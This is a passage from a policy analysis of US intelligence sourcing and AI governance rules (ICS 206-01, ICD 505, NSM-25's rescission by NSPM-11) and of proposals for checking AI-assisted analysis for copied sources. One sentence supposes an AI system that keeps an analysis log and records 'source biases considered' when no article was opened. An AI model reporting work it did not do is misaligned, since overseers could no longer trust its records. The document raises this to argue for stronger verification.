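Companies that sell data often get it from somebody else. A platform may gather posts from several social networks, estimate where each author was, score the tone, and sell the result as one feed. When the provider is not the original source, the standard calls for the citation to also record who owns or created the original data, where that data is hosted, and any changes made to it.

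Pangea Research first presents this as a requirement, then says a citation "should" include the details. If "should" is the standard's own word, an analyst who names only the vendor falls short of good practice but doesn't violate a requirement. Pangea Research also advises noting a platform's underlying sources "to the extent that's known".

The rule is still an improvement on ICD 206, under which analysts should cite the most original usable source. Now an analyst who has only the resold copy should also identify the original. The rule covers press reports as well as social media and economic data. If the analyst in the fuel example had cited the thirteen articles separately and followed the rule, all thirteen endnotes would have named the state news agency as the creator, and the repetition would have been hard to miss.

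Keeping the original also matters because, if a post is deleted, the resold copies can no longer be checked against it. The standard calls for citing the most stable location available. It also keeps ICD 206's one-year minimum for preserving sources that change, and Zubic says the period is longer for long-term products such as National Intelligence Estimates.

### Two feeds and one post

Suppose a resident of a port town posts a photograph of smoke at 14:05 and writes that the fuel depot has exploded. Company A collects the post directly from the social network. Company B buys it from a data broker, translates it and rewrites it as an alert. An analyst who subscribes to both companies receives two alerts within half an hour.

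| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Time of alert | 14:07 | 14:31 |
| Text | "Explosion at the fuel depot, big fire" | "Blast reported at energy site, severity high" |
| What the company changed | Added an estimated location | Translated and reworded the post, added a severity score |
| Endnote without provenance | Company A, alert 5120 | Company B, alert 88-C |
| Endnote with provenance | Post 7731, resident's account, Network P | Post 7731, resident's account, Network P, bought through a broker |

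Provenance in the endnotes traces both alerts to post 7731. Without it, the alerts look like separate reports because the endnotes name two companies and the wording and times differ. In the earlier calculation, a claim starts at 20% and each independent report triples the odds, so the analyst should count the alerts as one report and put the probability of an explosion at about 43%. Counting them as two would give 69%.

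This works only if both companies disclose where their alerts came from. Company B may treat its suppliers as a trade secret, or the broker may have removed the post's number. The analyst can then honestly write only that the origin of the second alert is unknown. This is still useful because the reader then knows not to count the alert as a full confirmation.

A rough calculation shows how much such an alert should change the estimate. Assume company B is equally likely to have copied the post or to have had its own source. A copy would arrive whether or not the depot had exploded. A report from a separate source would arrive 60% of the time if the explosion was real and 20% of the time if it wasn't. On average, the second alert had an 80% chance of arriving if the explosion was real and a 60% chance if it wasn't. It therefore multiplies the odds of an explosion by 80/60, or about 1.3, and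 raises the probability from 43% to 50%. An analyst under pressure is much more likely to write that two services have reported a blast than to make this adjustment.

Agencies could also reduce false confirmations by buying fewer overlapping data feeds. ODNI's *IC OSINT Strategy* for 2024 to 2026 sets the goal of coordinating purchases to avoid redundancy, though its aim is efficiency. Some overlap would remain, since two feeds bought for their different coverage can still carry the same post.

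### Where the citations fall short

The provenance rule identifies whoever created the data, but the claim may be older than the data. The resident may have seen the explosion or may have repeated a message from a cousin. If a neighbour posts the same rumour, two endnotes will correctly name two creators even though both posts repeat one story. The standard would not cover an intercepted phone call about the post, because the call is neither public nor commercial information. In the earlier example of the false port closure, the newspaper, the intercept and the informant would therefore still look like three sources.

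Somebody also has to compare the endnotes for repeated sources. In a long product, post 7731 might appear in both endnote 4 and endnote 31. Neither Pangea Research nor Zubic mentions a duty to check for this. A program could easily match post numbers, but it would need other methods where a company supplied only its own rewording of a post.

Federal News Network and MeriTalk both report that the standard calls on agencies to minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, which is the closest it comes to a check before publication. An analyst could satisfy that provision by rating two data vendors as generally reliable, without discovering that both had sold the same post.

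Citing an AI tool gives readers even less information about independence. Pangea Research compares a model's training data to a human source's access, meaning what the source was in a position to know. The comparison works for an image-recognition model, which learned to identify tankers from its training images, but it works poorly for a summarising tool. The tool's information about the fuel shortage came from the fourteen articles it received that morning, which even a perfect description of its training data would not mention.

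*Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) came closer to what readers need. Using the descriptors in ICD 206 as a template, it recommended that AI products disclose their training data and the data that had "the greatest impact on the model prediction". For a summary of fourteen articles, a simpler start would be to list the articles so that a reviewer could look for a shared origin, but the list would not show how much weight the model gave to the one radio station that disagreed.

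The standard is also unlikely to keep a badly sourced product from being published. According to Mason, ODNI is responsible for implementing it broadly and consistently, but the parent directive, ICD 206, gives ODNI no express power to stop publication. In a crisis, ICD 206 allows sourcing to be added late, and this exception presumably covers ICS 206-01 too. An explosion at a fuel depot is the kind of event that would call for it, so officials might act on the two alerts before anyone had traced them.

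### Reception and use

Practitioners welcomed the standard. Eliot Jardines, a former head of open-source work at ODNI who now helps run the OSINT Foundation, told Federal News Network that it had made citing these sources "much easier to do". He also liked that it was unclassified, because companies and universities can use it to train future analysts. Wilkinson, who leads the foundation's practitioners committee, expected it to help with joint training among allies. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen said that one private firm planned to model its own sourcing standards on it. This praise for the standard's clarity and openness came within weeks of publication, from people who work to promote the discipline, and is not evidence that analysts now catch more copied reports.

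ODNI's Jason Barrett, who led the intelligence community's open-source work, called the standard a "foundational document" and the first of several updates, and accepted that some people would find it incomplete. Rasmussen warned that analysts "can't outsource this out to a machine" and that people had to do their part. The accounts of the standard mention no specific task that would put this warning into practice, such as reading the articles behind a summary.

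ODNI (2025) added the standard to its public database in March 2025 but does not appear to have published compliance figures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has adopted a blunter form of disclosure. Its director, Frank Whitworth, said in June 2025 that it was labelling products that AI had made and that had "not been touched by human hands", according to ExecutiveGov. He described the agency as the first in the intelligence community to use such a label routinely. A commander can see from the label that nobody has reviewed the product, which may not be clear from a list of model settings.

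Others are still working out the details. OSINT Combine's *Citing AI used in OSINT Workflows*, a guide from a training company, covers when analysts should cite AI and when they need not. In *From Guidance to Proof*, Wright and Ysart (2026) call for a worldwide standard that also grades intelligence and makes investigators accountable for their use of AI and translation. Including translation is sensible because a shared model can spread one error widely. A temporary U.S. Space Force memorandum (2026) sets rules for units that handle commercial data, mainly to protect personal information about Americans.

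## The 2025 AI directive and the change of presidential policy in 2026

The 2024 sourcing standard governs what an analyst writes down after using an AI tool, while other rules govern the tools themselves. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), and in January 2025 the DNI built on it with ICD 505, a directive on AI that binds every intelligence agency. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. Some of ICD 505's content came from that memorandum, so part of the directive now refers to rules that are no longer in force.

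### Reports based solely on AI output

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, directed the heads of national security departments to issue guidance on managing the risks of AI. Most of the detail was in a companion document of the same date, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), or "AI Framework". It consisted largely of duties, unlike the separate 2020 ethics framework, which contained questions. The AI Framework applied to AI in national security systems, the computer systems the government uses for intelligence, military command and similar work.

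Two of its provisions concerned intelligence analysis. One prohibited agencies from disseminating analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without a warning that let readers recognise this. The other presumed that using AI as the "sole means" of producing and disseminating finished analysis was a high-impact use, which an agency could allow only if it followed a list of minimum practices. An agency could therefore publish an assessment that no person had written if it labelled the assessment and followed those practices.

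The warning applied to assessments based "solely" on AI output, which left unclear how much human work would remove the requirement. Suppose an AI system drafts an assessment from fourteen articles and an analyst corrects two commas. On a loose reading, the warning is no longer needed because a person has contributed. It makes more sense to take "based" as referring to the evidence and reasoning, which the commas do not change. But even on that reading, the warning might not apply if the analyst had opened one of the articles and found nothing to correct, because the assessment would no longer rest only on what the AI had produced. Readers would then see no warning, even though nobody had looked at the other thirteen articles.

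The AI Framework also had a broader test, under which a use was high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. An AI-drafted assessment of whether an enemy was about to attack would seem to qualify, even with an analyst's name on it. However, agencies had to apply this test to each use of AI, and an official deciding whether a drafting tool was high-impact could hardly know which decisions its drafts would later inform.

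### The minimum practices and their waivers

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following the minimum practices for high-impact AI. They had to assess each system's purpose and risks, test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Operators needed training on the specific product, including its limits and likely failures. Agencies also had to counter "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and to establish clear human accountability for decisions based on AI.

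One practice came close to addressing source diversity by requiring agencies to document, as far as practicable, whether a system's data came from a reliable source. This included data the system processed in use, so the requirement could cover the newspapers fed into a summarising tool. But, as with the 2020 framework, an agency would document this once for the whole tool.

The practice on human review called for "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of AI-based decisions and actions. Because of the "or", an agency could arguably comply by supervising the system without having anyone consider each output.

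The waiver rules, reproduced in the AGORA archive's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), also let an agency's chief AI officer waive one of these practices for a particular system for up to a year and then renew the waiver. One permitted reason was that the practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to make the decision personally, justify it in writing, and report it to the president's national security adviser within three days. The DNI had to publish the number of waivers each year. No officer could waive the ban on unlabelled AI-only reports, because it was a prohibition and not a minimum practice.

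A waiver of this kind is an imprecise way to meet a deadline. ICD 206's crisis exception applies to a single product, but a chief AI officer who waived operator training during a crisis would have waived it for every product analysts wrote with the system until the waiver ended.

### Accountability and the power to reject

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed Intelligence Community Directive 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The original directive had AI officials coordinate with the intelligence community's chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later amended it to reflect Trump's orders ending diversity programmes. The amendment removed the reference to that official and left the provisions on analysis unchanged.

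Section D.6 makes intelligence personnel "responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI, so an agency cannot blame a false assessment on its software. But "personnel" could mean the analyst who used the summary, the manager who approved the draft or the engineer who set the filter, and the directive does not divide the responsibility among them. If the analyst trusts the engineer's tests and the engineer expects the analyst to read the articles, each could assume the other had done the checking. Officials who handled Curveball's reports made similar assumptions.

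The section also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. This rule is broader than the AI Framework's because it still applies after an analyst edits the data. However, an agency may omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods.

A broad notice may also become less useful as AI spreads. If systems translate, rank and summarise most of what analysts read, the watermark could appear on nearly every product. It would not help readers distinguish a linguist-checked translation from an unchecked summary. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's label for products made without human involvement covers fewer products but gives a clearer warning.

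The provision closest to a requirement for human review is a sentence in D.6, under which personnel "shall be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's findings when appropriate. It allows staff to do this but does not oblige them to. An agency could comply by giving analysts a "reject" button they were free to use, and an analyst who never used it would not violate the provision. The power to reject findings is also of little use without the underlying evidence. An analyst who can read an AI summary of an informant's reports, but not the reports themselves, can reject the summary only on general suspicion.

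### A duty on the design of the tool

Section D.7.b requires agencies to maintain traceability between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". If the earlier fuel-summary tool were traceable, a reviewer could go from its summary to the fourteen articles behind it without having to search for them. But D.7.b does not require the system to record that thirteen of those articles came from the state news agency.

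The provision could matter more for filters. In the earlier port search, all 4,000 documents are inputs, so D.7.b, read literally, would require the system to keep a record of the 3,940 it dropped. A list of that many document numbers is easy to store. ICD 206 requires no such record. But the D.7.b provision appears in a paragraph on handling rules, such as restrictions on who may see a report, and may only be meant to carry those restrictions over to the output. Even read literally, it does not require a reviewer to open the record.

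Section D.7.c requires agencies, "when relevant", to design and deploy AI so that it enables personnel to meet analytic standards, including the older directives ICD 203 and ICD 206. This duty falls on the people who build, buy and install the system, and it does not change analysts' own duties. For example, a tool can make it easy to compare the origins of three reports, but D.7.c does not require the analyst to compare them.

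A poor tool may also comply. Software that fills in the originator, date and descriptor for every endnote helps the analyst meet the mandatory parts of ICD 206. In the fuel example, however, it would produce fourteen correct endnotes and leave the reader thinking that the claim had been confirmed thirteen times.

D.7.c adds more to ICD 203, which did not require the agency in the earlier port example to reveal its translation threshold. Under D.7.c, a tool that hides such a setting arguably prevents the analyst from disclosing methods and assumptions as ICD 203 expects. The analyst can cite that to request the setting, and the agency can cite it to reject the tool.

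The natural time to raise this is before anyone uses the tool, since section D.5.c requires agencies to evaluate and approve each AI system for its intended use. For the fuel tool, an approver could ask the developer to keep the news agency's credit on each article and group the articles by that credit. If an article takes three minutes to check, an analyst would need 42 minutes to check all fourteen, but only six to check one from each of the two origins. The directive does not specifically require this feature, so someone has to request it.

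### Audits, ethics guidance and free tools

ICD 505 requires agencies to audit their AI periodically for performance and for compliance with "relevant guidance", and to let their personnel review and verify the results. It sets no interval and does not require an outside auditor. An audit of the fuel tool would probably repeat the test that compared 200 summaries with their articles, and the tool would probably pass again. Auditors who counted ICD 206 as relevant guidance could instead check twenty finished products to see how often separate endnotes led back to one origin. That would measure the problem, but only after readers had received the products.

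The directive also requires agencies to track "AI provenance", but the phrase refers to the AI model. Agencies record each model in a central registry, which can help an auditor find out which version wrote a summary but doesn't show an analyst where an informant got their information.

Section D.3.d of ICD 505 requires agencies to follow the 2020 ethics principles and framework. This goes further than the 2024 AI Framework, which only encouraged agencies to draw on the ethics framework. But ICD 505 lists this requirement among the safeguards for civil liberties and privacy, so an agency could argue that only the questions about those subjects are binding. The text does not limit the requirement in that way, so an analyst could reply that the question "How do you know this?" is binding too. Under either reading, the ethics framework lets its users decide which questions apply.

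Most of ICD 505 does not apply to free public AI tools. The exemption covers a tool if anyone can use it without charge, the agency uses it on the same terms as the public and has not modified it, and agency staff use it lawfully. The directive's rules on notices, traceability, design and audits therefore do not cover an analyst who pastes fourteen public articles into a free chatbot. Those rules apply if the agency pays for a version with extra features or modifies the model.

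A practical argument for the exemption is that an agency cannot redesign or audit a company's public website. The finished product must still meet ICD 203 and, if it is of a listed type, ICD 206. Section D.5.b, the directive's main provision on risk, also applies to free tools. It requires an intelligence community risk framework that includes, at a minimum, the restrictions and practices in NSM-25 and the AI Framework. The ban on unlabelled AI-only reports therefore covered free tools, but only because the section referred to presidential policy.

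### What the June 2026 memorandum removed

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, ensure their systems are reliable and controllable, and hold commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It does not mention analytic standards, the sources behind an assessment or warnings on AI-written reports. The memorandum "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

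NSPM-11 does not define "associated guidance". The phrase surely includes the AI Framework, which the Biden White House wrote to carry out NSM-25. It might also include ICD 505, because a paragraph in ICD 505 describes it as advancing NSM-25's goals. But ICD 505 takes its authority from the National Security Act, the 2023 intelligence authorisation act and a long-standing executive order on intelligence, and NSPM-11 rescinds none of them. NSPM-11 also orders agencies to update their existing policies after new guidance comes out, which suggests that those policies continue in the meantime. ICD 505 probably remains in force, with the following gaps.

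| Part of ICD 505 | Link to NSM-25 | Likely position since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability, notices and the power to reject (D.6) | None | In force |
| Traceability and design (D.7.b and D.7.c) | None | In force |
| Audits (D.4.c) | Only through "relevant guidance" | In force, with less guidance to audit against |
| The 2020 ethics guidance (D.3.d) | None | In force |
| Impact assessments (D.3.e) | Must be consistent with NSM-25 and the AI Framework | Still required, but only guidance from ODNI's civil liberties officer remains as a benchmark |
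| Risk framework and use restrictions (D.5.b) | Must include the rules in NSM-25 and the AI Framework | Still required, but its minimum content is in doubt |

Agencies will probably treat the reference to the AI Framework in D.5.b as having no effect until someone replaces it, because few officials would want to defend the continued use of rules that the president had just rescinded as a burden. A lawyer could still argue that D.5.b survived intact because ICD 505 adopted the Framework's rules as its own in January 2025, making them part of the directive regardless of what later happened to the original. The DNI may also add restrictions, so ODNI could keep the old ones under its own authority.

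This leaves the free chatbot with almost no rules under ICD 505, because D.5.b was the only provision that applied to it. For other tools, D.6 partly replaces the ban on unlabelled AI-only reports by requiring a notice. The notice covers more products than the ban did, but an agency can omit it for operational reasons, which the AI Framework did not allow.

The rules on waivers have also become harder to interpret. ICD 505 lets agencies waive minimum practices and requires them to report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days. The one-year limit on waivers and the requirement for a written justification were in the AI Framework, so an agency could now claim that neither applies.

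### The policies due in the autumn

The gap was meant to be temporary. NSPM-11 gave the interagency Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. A classified annex was due by the same date. Staff training, a joint risk strategy and standard methods for testing AI were due by 3 October.

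Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reported on 15 June that Trump had signed a policy re-establishing the committee responsible for the AI rules, so the committee was being set up again during the 90-day period. It is unclear whether the new rules came out on time, or whether ODNI has revised ICD 505 to match them.

The intelligence community's public list of AI documents offers a little evidence about whether the 2024 AI Framework is still binding. In July 2026 the list, then called *AI Ethics*, still included the framework, a month after NSPM-11 had rescinded its parent memorandum. By November the page was called *SI Ethics* and the document titles used "SI" in place of "AI", but the list still included the 2024 framework and no successor. Agencies had been ordered to change the terminology, so the edit is weak evidence that anyone considers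 the framework binding. The lack of a successor on the list is also inconclusive, since the government may not publish the new policy.

The same list includes interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most chatbots. Whether that guidance is still in force probably depends on its origin. If ODNI wrote it to implement NSM-25, it would count as "associated guidance" and would have ended with the memorandum. If ODNI issued it under the DNI's own powers, it could remain in force like ICD 505.

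Enforcement also depends on having a chief AI officer. ICD 505 makes that officer accountable for implementing the directive, setting up the risk framework and receiving waivers. Haines designated someone for the post, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether anyone was still doing the job. If the post is empty, waivers that agencies report on time may go unread.

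### Removed guardrails or continuity

Experts disagree about how much NSPM-11 changed. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 had no framework of prohibited uses and minimum practices like the one that came with NSM-25. It also criticised NSPM-11 for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the country. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

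Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In his essay, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" because both memoranda hold people responsible for what AI does, an approach that experts from both parties have long supported. But he added that accountability works only if those enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he questioned whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

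His co-author Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argued that NSPM-11 requires both speed and safeguards and was not deregulation. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested the most advanced models with the companies' voluntary cooperation, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and writes assurance into contracts. Nguyen also stressed that such a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it.

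For intelligence analysis, EPIC's description of the text is accurate. The AI Framework required a warning on AI-only reports, training for operators and steps against automation bias, and NSPM-11 replaced these with a general training programme and promises of later guidance. However, EPIC was writing four days after Trump signed NSPM-11, and the later guidance could restore some of the lost requirements. NSPM-11 requires the governance policy to be as consistent as is appropriate with OMB's 2025 rules for civilian systems, which still require testing, operator training and human oversight for high-impact AI.

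Horowitz's view holds for the narrower question of source checking, though for a reason he did not give. Neither president's memorandum required a person to check whether two sources shared an origin. Both made someone accountable for the result, but an analyst can be accountable for a report based on thirteen outlets without opening any of their articles. The rescission removed a warning and some training that might have made such an analyst more careful, but the rescinded memorandum had not imposed a duty to check.

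### The intelligence bills

Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law, and the intelligence bills for fiscal year 2027 would do a little of this. According to the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the committee approved its bill in May 2026 by 14 votes to 3. The full Senate had not yet passed the bill when the committee explained its contents in August. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed a separate version on 20 July, with what its chairman called "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race".

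Section 603 of the Senate bill would codify ICD 203, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A DNI can now rewrite the analytic standards without asking Congress, and a statute would prevent that. But the committee describes the section as covering "all-source intelligence products", while ICD 203 applies to every analytic product. A stand-alone summary of foreign news might therefore fall outside the law. If Congress keeps the directive's wording, the law would say only that analysts "should" state a linchpin assumption, without requiring it. The committee's report lists no similar provision for ICD 206 or ICD 505.

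The Senate bill's strictest AI provision concerns targeting. Section 706 would have the DNI require labels on AI outputs that help to select targets for lethal strikes. For other intelligence, section 703 would only direct the chief AI officer to review the existing labelling policies, though that review could still be useful if it settled what "substantially influenced" means. Section 703 would also require guidance on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and a review of how agencies control the information such systems use. Section 705 would require reports to Congress before agencies deploy a novel use of AI, so the committees could ask how analysts are supposed to check its output.

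The House bill would put more money into advanced models and require an evaluation of how AI could help manage the collection of open-source material. House members had tried to reform open-source intelligence in the fiscal 2026 bill, but the final text did not include those reforms.

The House bill would also establish the chief AI officer by statute, so a DNI could not let the post lapse. The Senate bill would give that officer new work but abolish the intelligence community's chief data officer. ICD 505 makes the chief data officer responsible for setting minimum standards for documenting AI training data, so ODNI would have to assign that responsibility to someone else if the Senate provision became law.

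## Proposals from think tanks and intelligence officers

Researchers and intelligence officers have also proposed ways to control AI-assisted analysis. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) recommends new guidance on what to tell readers about AI, and a programme to accredit the tools. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) drafts a new requirement for ICD 203. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) proposes moving part of the review into software. A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, proposes extending American sourcing standards to cover what goes into an AI system. Others want policy changes so that agencies can adopt AI faster.

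| Remedy | Who would act | When | Who would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the reader about the AI | The analyst | When writing the product | Nobody named |
| Put a duty on the analyst | The analyst | While forming the judgment | Existing reviewers only |
| Check drafts with software | The author, using an AI tool | Before a manager sees the draft | Fewer managers than now |
| Accredit the tool | Technical experts | Before analysts rely on it | A central programme that accredits each agency's process |

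None of these designs would require a person to establish that two sources have separate origins. Hughes and colleagues and SCSP discuss the variety of material analysts see, and The Cipher Brief's article refers to independent corroboration. McMahon's draft mentions only the analyst's own judgment and ability to explain it.

### What British officials wanted to know

Hughes and colleagues wrote their study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to the UK government, the study was commissioned by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for senior decision-makers.

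The researchers asked what such people need to hear before they act on "AI-enriched" intelligence, or insights drawn wholly or partly from machine learning. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they reviewed the literature and spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise on election security, in which 16 senior officials responded to assessments based on invented outputs from a plausible AI classifier.

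The officials questioned the AI's findings much more closely than they usually question other intelligence. They trusted it more to spot an event than to explain its cause, and would not take high-stakes action on its output alone. All were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources that people could interpret. Those who understood the technology led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant "didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

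This is evidence of what reassures officials, not that the reassurance is justified. The researchers describe no comparison group that saw the same assessments without AI, and they warn that people may behave differently when they know they are being watched. Corroboration helps only if the second source has a separate origin. In the earlier port example, an official might doubt an AI system that inferred the closure from press reports, then accept the claim once the informant confirmed it, even though the informant was only repeating the newspaper's story.

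Britain's published standards for intelligence assessment leave the same gap. They come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office the government created in response to the Butler Review. Assessments should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. "Comprehensive" relates to the variety of sources, and "auditable" to whether someone can check the work afterwards. But Hughes and colleagues apply "independent" to the assessment, not its sources. They worry that analysts who think AI infallible will stop challenging it. None of the eight words refers to assumptions, though rigour presumably includes them. ICD 203 has a separate standard for assumptions.

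AI makes some of these standards harder to reconcile. Hughes and colleagues argue that an analyst who refuses to use a proven tool fails to meet the "comprehensive" standard, because important material will go unread. They also warn that a tool tuned to familiar data may search the same body of material repeatedly and leave the rest unsearched. Checking its output by hand could correct this, but might take up all the time the tool had saved and make the assessment late.

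### Telling the reader

The study recommends that PHIA write standard terms for describing AI's limitations and set a threshold for mentioning AI. It also describes how an analyst could turn technical details, such as error rates, precision and recall, and the origin of the training data, into a short statement. The analyst would first reduce these details to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help the analyst choose a word from Britain's standard scale of likelihood and describe the strength of the evidence. Officials who wanted more could ask for a technical annex, and experts could brief them just before an important meeting.

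The single rating describes the tool, so it leaves out how the sources are related. The hypothetical fuel-summary tool's summaries matched their articles 96% of the time. Suppose the claim of a shortage has a 43% chance of being true, as the earlier calculation found for a claim with one report behind it. If the two chances are unrelated, the probability that the summary is faithful and the claim is true is 0.96 × 0.43, or about 41%. An official who saw only the tool's high rating could easily think the probability was closer to 96%.

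Hughes and colleagues would reply that the analyst has to account for such limits before writing. Most products would then need to say only that AI was used, and they fear that more detail about a tool could lead officials to give it too much weight. One interviewee thought that a report that demands any skill or interpretation from its reader "has gone wrong". This is fair to busy ministers, but it leaves all the checking to the analyst, and Hughes and colleagues name nobody to confirm that the analyst has done it.

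The Cipher Brief's article proposes disclosing more, including the data that went into the AI, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing a particular model. ICS 206-01 already calls for the model and prompt when analysts use AI on public or commercial information, so the proposal would mainly extend disclosure to classified material and add the reasons for choosing the model. The article also says that analysts can be useful by helping decision-makers learn which reports can be "independently corroborated", but it does not include this among its proposed additions to the standards.

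In July 2026 another article in The Cipher Brief suggested replacing the finished product with a searchable log of the analysis, including the hypotheses the analyst considered and the biases of each source. The article argued that analysts had left these details out because they had too much material to handle, and that AI now eases that workload.

Such a log would help with enforcement, because a manager could look for the entry in which the analyst traced the thirteen outlets to their origin and hold the assessment back if there was none. But an AI system that keeps the log could write "source biases considered" when nobody had opened an article, so the entry would need to list the documents the analyst had read and what they showed.

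### A duty on the analyst

McMahon, a senior US government analyst, wrote the proposal as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. It would add a paragraph to ICD 203's standard on objectivity. Analysts who use generative AI to inform a judgment "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and must be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. They would also have to follow the 2020 ethics framework. The proposal's "must" is stronger than the "should" in ICD 203's existing text on stating assumptions.

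*AI and Expertise*, by Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, gives a reason for placing responsibility with the analyst. The article, published in the September 2026 issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret events for them. If the analyst then delegates the reading to an AI system, the policymaker is one step further from the evidence, and the analyst may be the last person in the chain who can still open the reports.

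McMahon's draft creates no record that the analyst has complied with it, but a manager could enforce it by asking the analyst to explain the judgment aloud. In the fuel example, an analyst who cited thirteen outlets against one would arguably satisfy the draft, unless the manager also asked where the thirteen got their story.

The draft also covers only assessments and judgments, not data that AI has processed. McMahon argues that AI already sorts and retrieves so much material that analysts may not know when it has affected their evidence, and that a statement about its use would be "uncertain at best". That is probably true, but it means the draft would not cover the translation threshold that hid the harbour notices in the port example.

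McMahon provides the best evidence against relying only on a duty to think independently. In several studies of people doing office work, some produced more and better work with AI, while others did worse. Many accepted the tool's output instead of using their own judgment. Telling people to think independently may have little effect if they believe they already do.

McMahon would therefore add training and a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine a failure before it happens. One committee would invent scenarios in which agencies use AI to assess a crisis, and another would work out how the AI could mislead them. A standing group would also study AI's effects on the analytic standards and recommend changes. The pre-mortem could expose the thirteen-outlet problem with little effort if the first committee included copied reports in its scenarios.

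Analysts also need to keep the skills the duty requires. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, advise the US Department of the Air Force to plan for a decline in those skills as it adopts AI. Their suggestions include datasets that train analysts to recognise useful information. Instructors could hide several copies of one report in such a dataset and ask trainees to find them. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, also stresses training, precautions against biased data and clear limits on where commanders use AI.

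ODNI has not added McMahon's proposed paragraph to ICD 203. ICD 505, which came seven months after the proposal, overlaps with it on accountability and the ethics framework, but there is no sign that the proposal led to the directive.

### Checks in software

Some of McMahon's requirements apply to the tool rather than the analyst. The tool should mark direct quotations and cite the documents it used, so that an analyst can reproduce its findings. It should separate facts from interpretation. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team watches an espionage suspect drive through red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. The tool should report those actions and not just that the suspect drove "evasively". If it suggests that the suspect was trying to escape surveillance, it should cite a source that describes such behaviour. It should revise the finding if a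 later report shows that somebody else was driving.

These would be good tests of whether a tool exposes its assumptions. McMahon also wants the tool to offer a plausible alternative and explain why that alternative is less persuasive. The tests are weaker on sources, because a tool could pass them while citing two surveillance reports that both copied the same officer's notes.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American nonprofit that studies technology and national security, held workshops with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in Washington and Canberra in November 2023 and February 2024. Participants suggested that if AI let authors check their own sourcing and reasoning, drafts would need fewer layers of management review and reach policymakers sooner. One participant from the private sector expected that the jobs of first- and second-line supervisors would need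 rethinking, because review is central to them.

The time saved would come from removing people who can hold a draft back. That might be acceptable for faults software can detect, such as a missing endnote, but not for copied reports, which cannot be identified from the draft alone. Supervisors often miss copied reports too, but an experienced one may remember who owns the newspapers cited.

SCSP recommends that people keep control and that AI output meet ICD 203 and ICD 206. It suggests treating the AI as a source when nobody can fully explain how the model reached its output. Analysts would judge the AI on its record, look for corroboration elsewhere and examine a random selection of its inputs.

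Random checks are a good way to measure a tool's reliability, but they do much less to protect a particular assessment. If 5% of a tool's summaries have a serious fault, a person who compares 20 of them with their inputs has a 64% chance of finding at least one faulty summary. If staff examine one summary in 20, a faulty summary behind a briefing has a 95% chance of going out unexamined.

Practitioners at the workshops also warned against filters that pass on only the most relevant reports, because analysts gain expertise and notice new trends partly by reading material at the edge of their subject. A separate recommendation is that agencies archive the training data and settings of systems that make high-impact assessments. In the port example, this would have allowed a reviewer to find the translation threshold.

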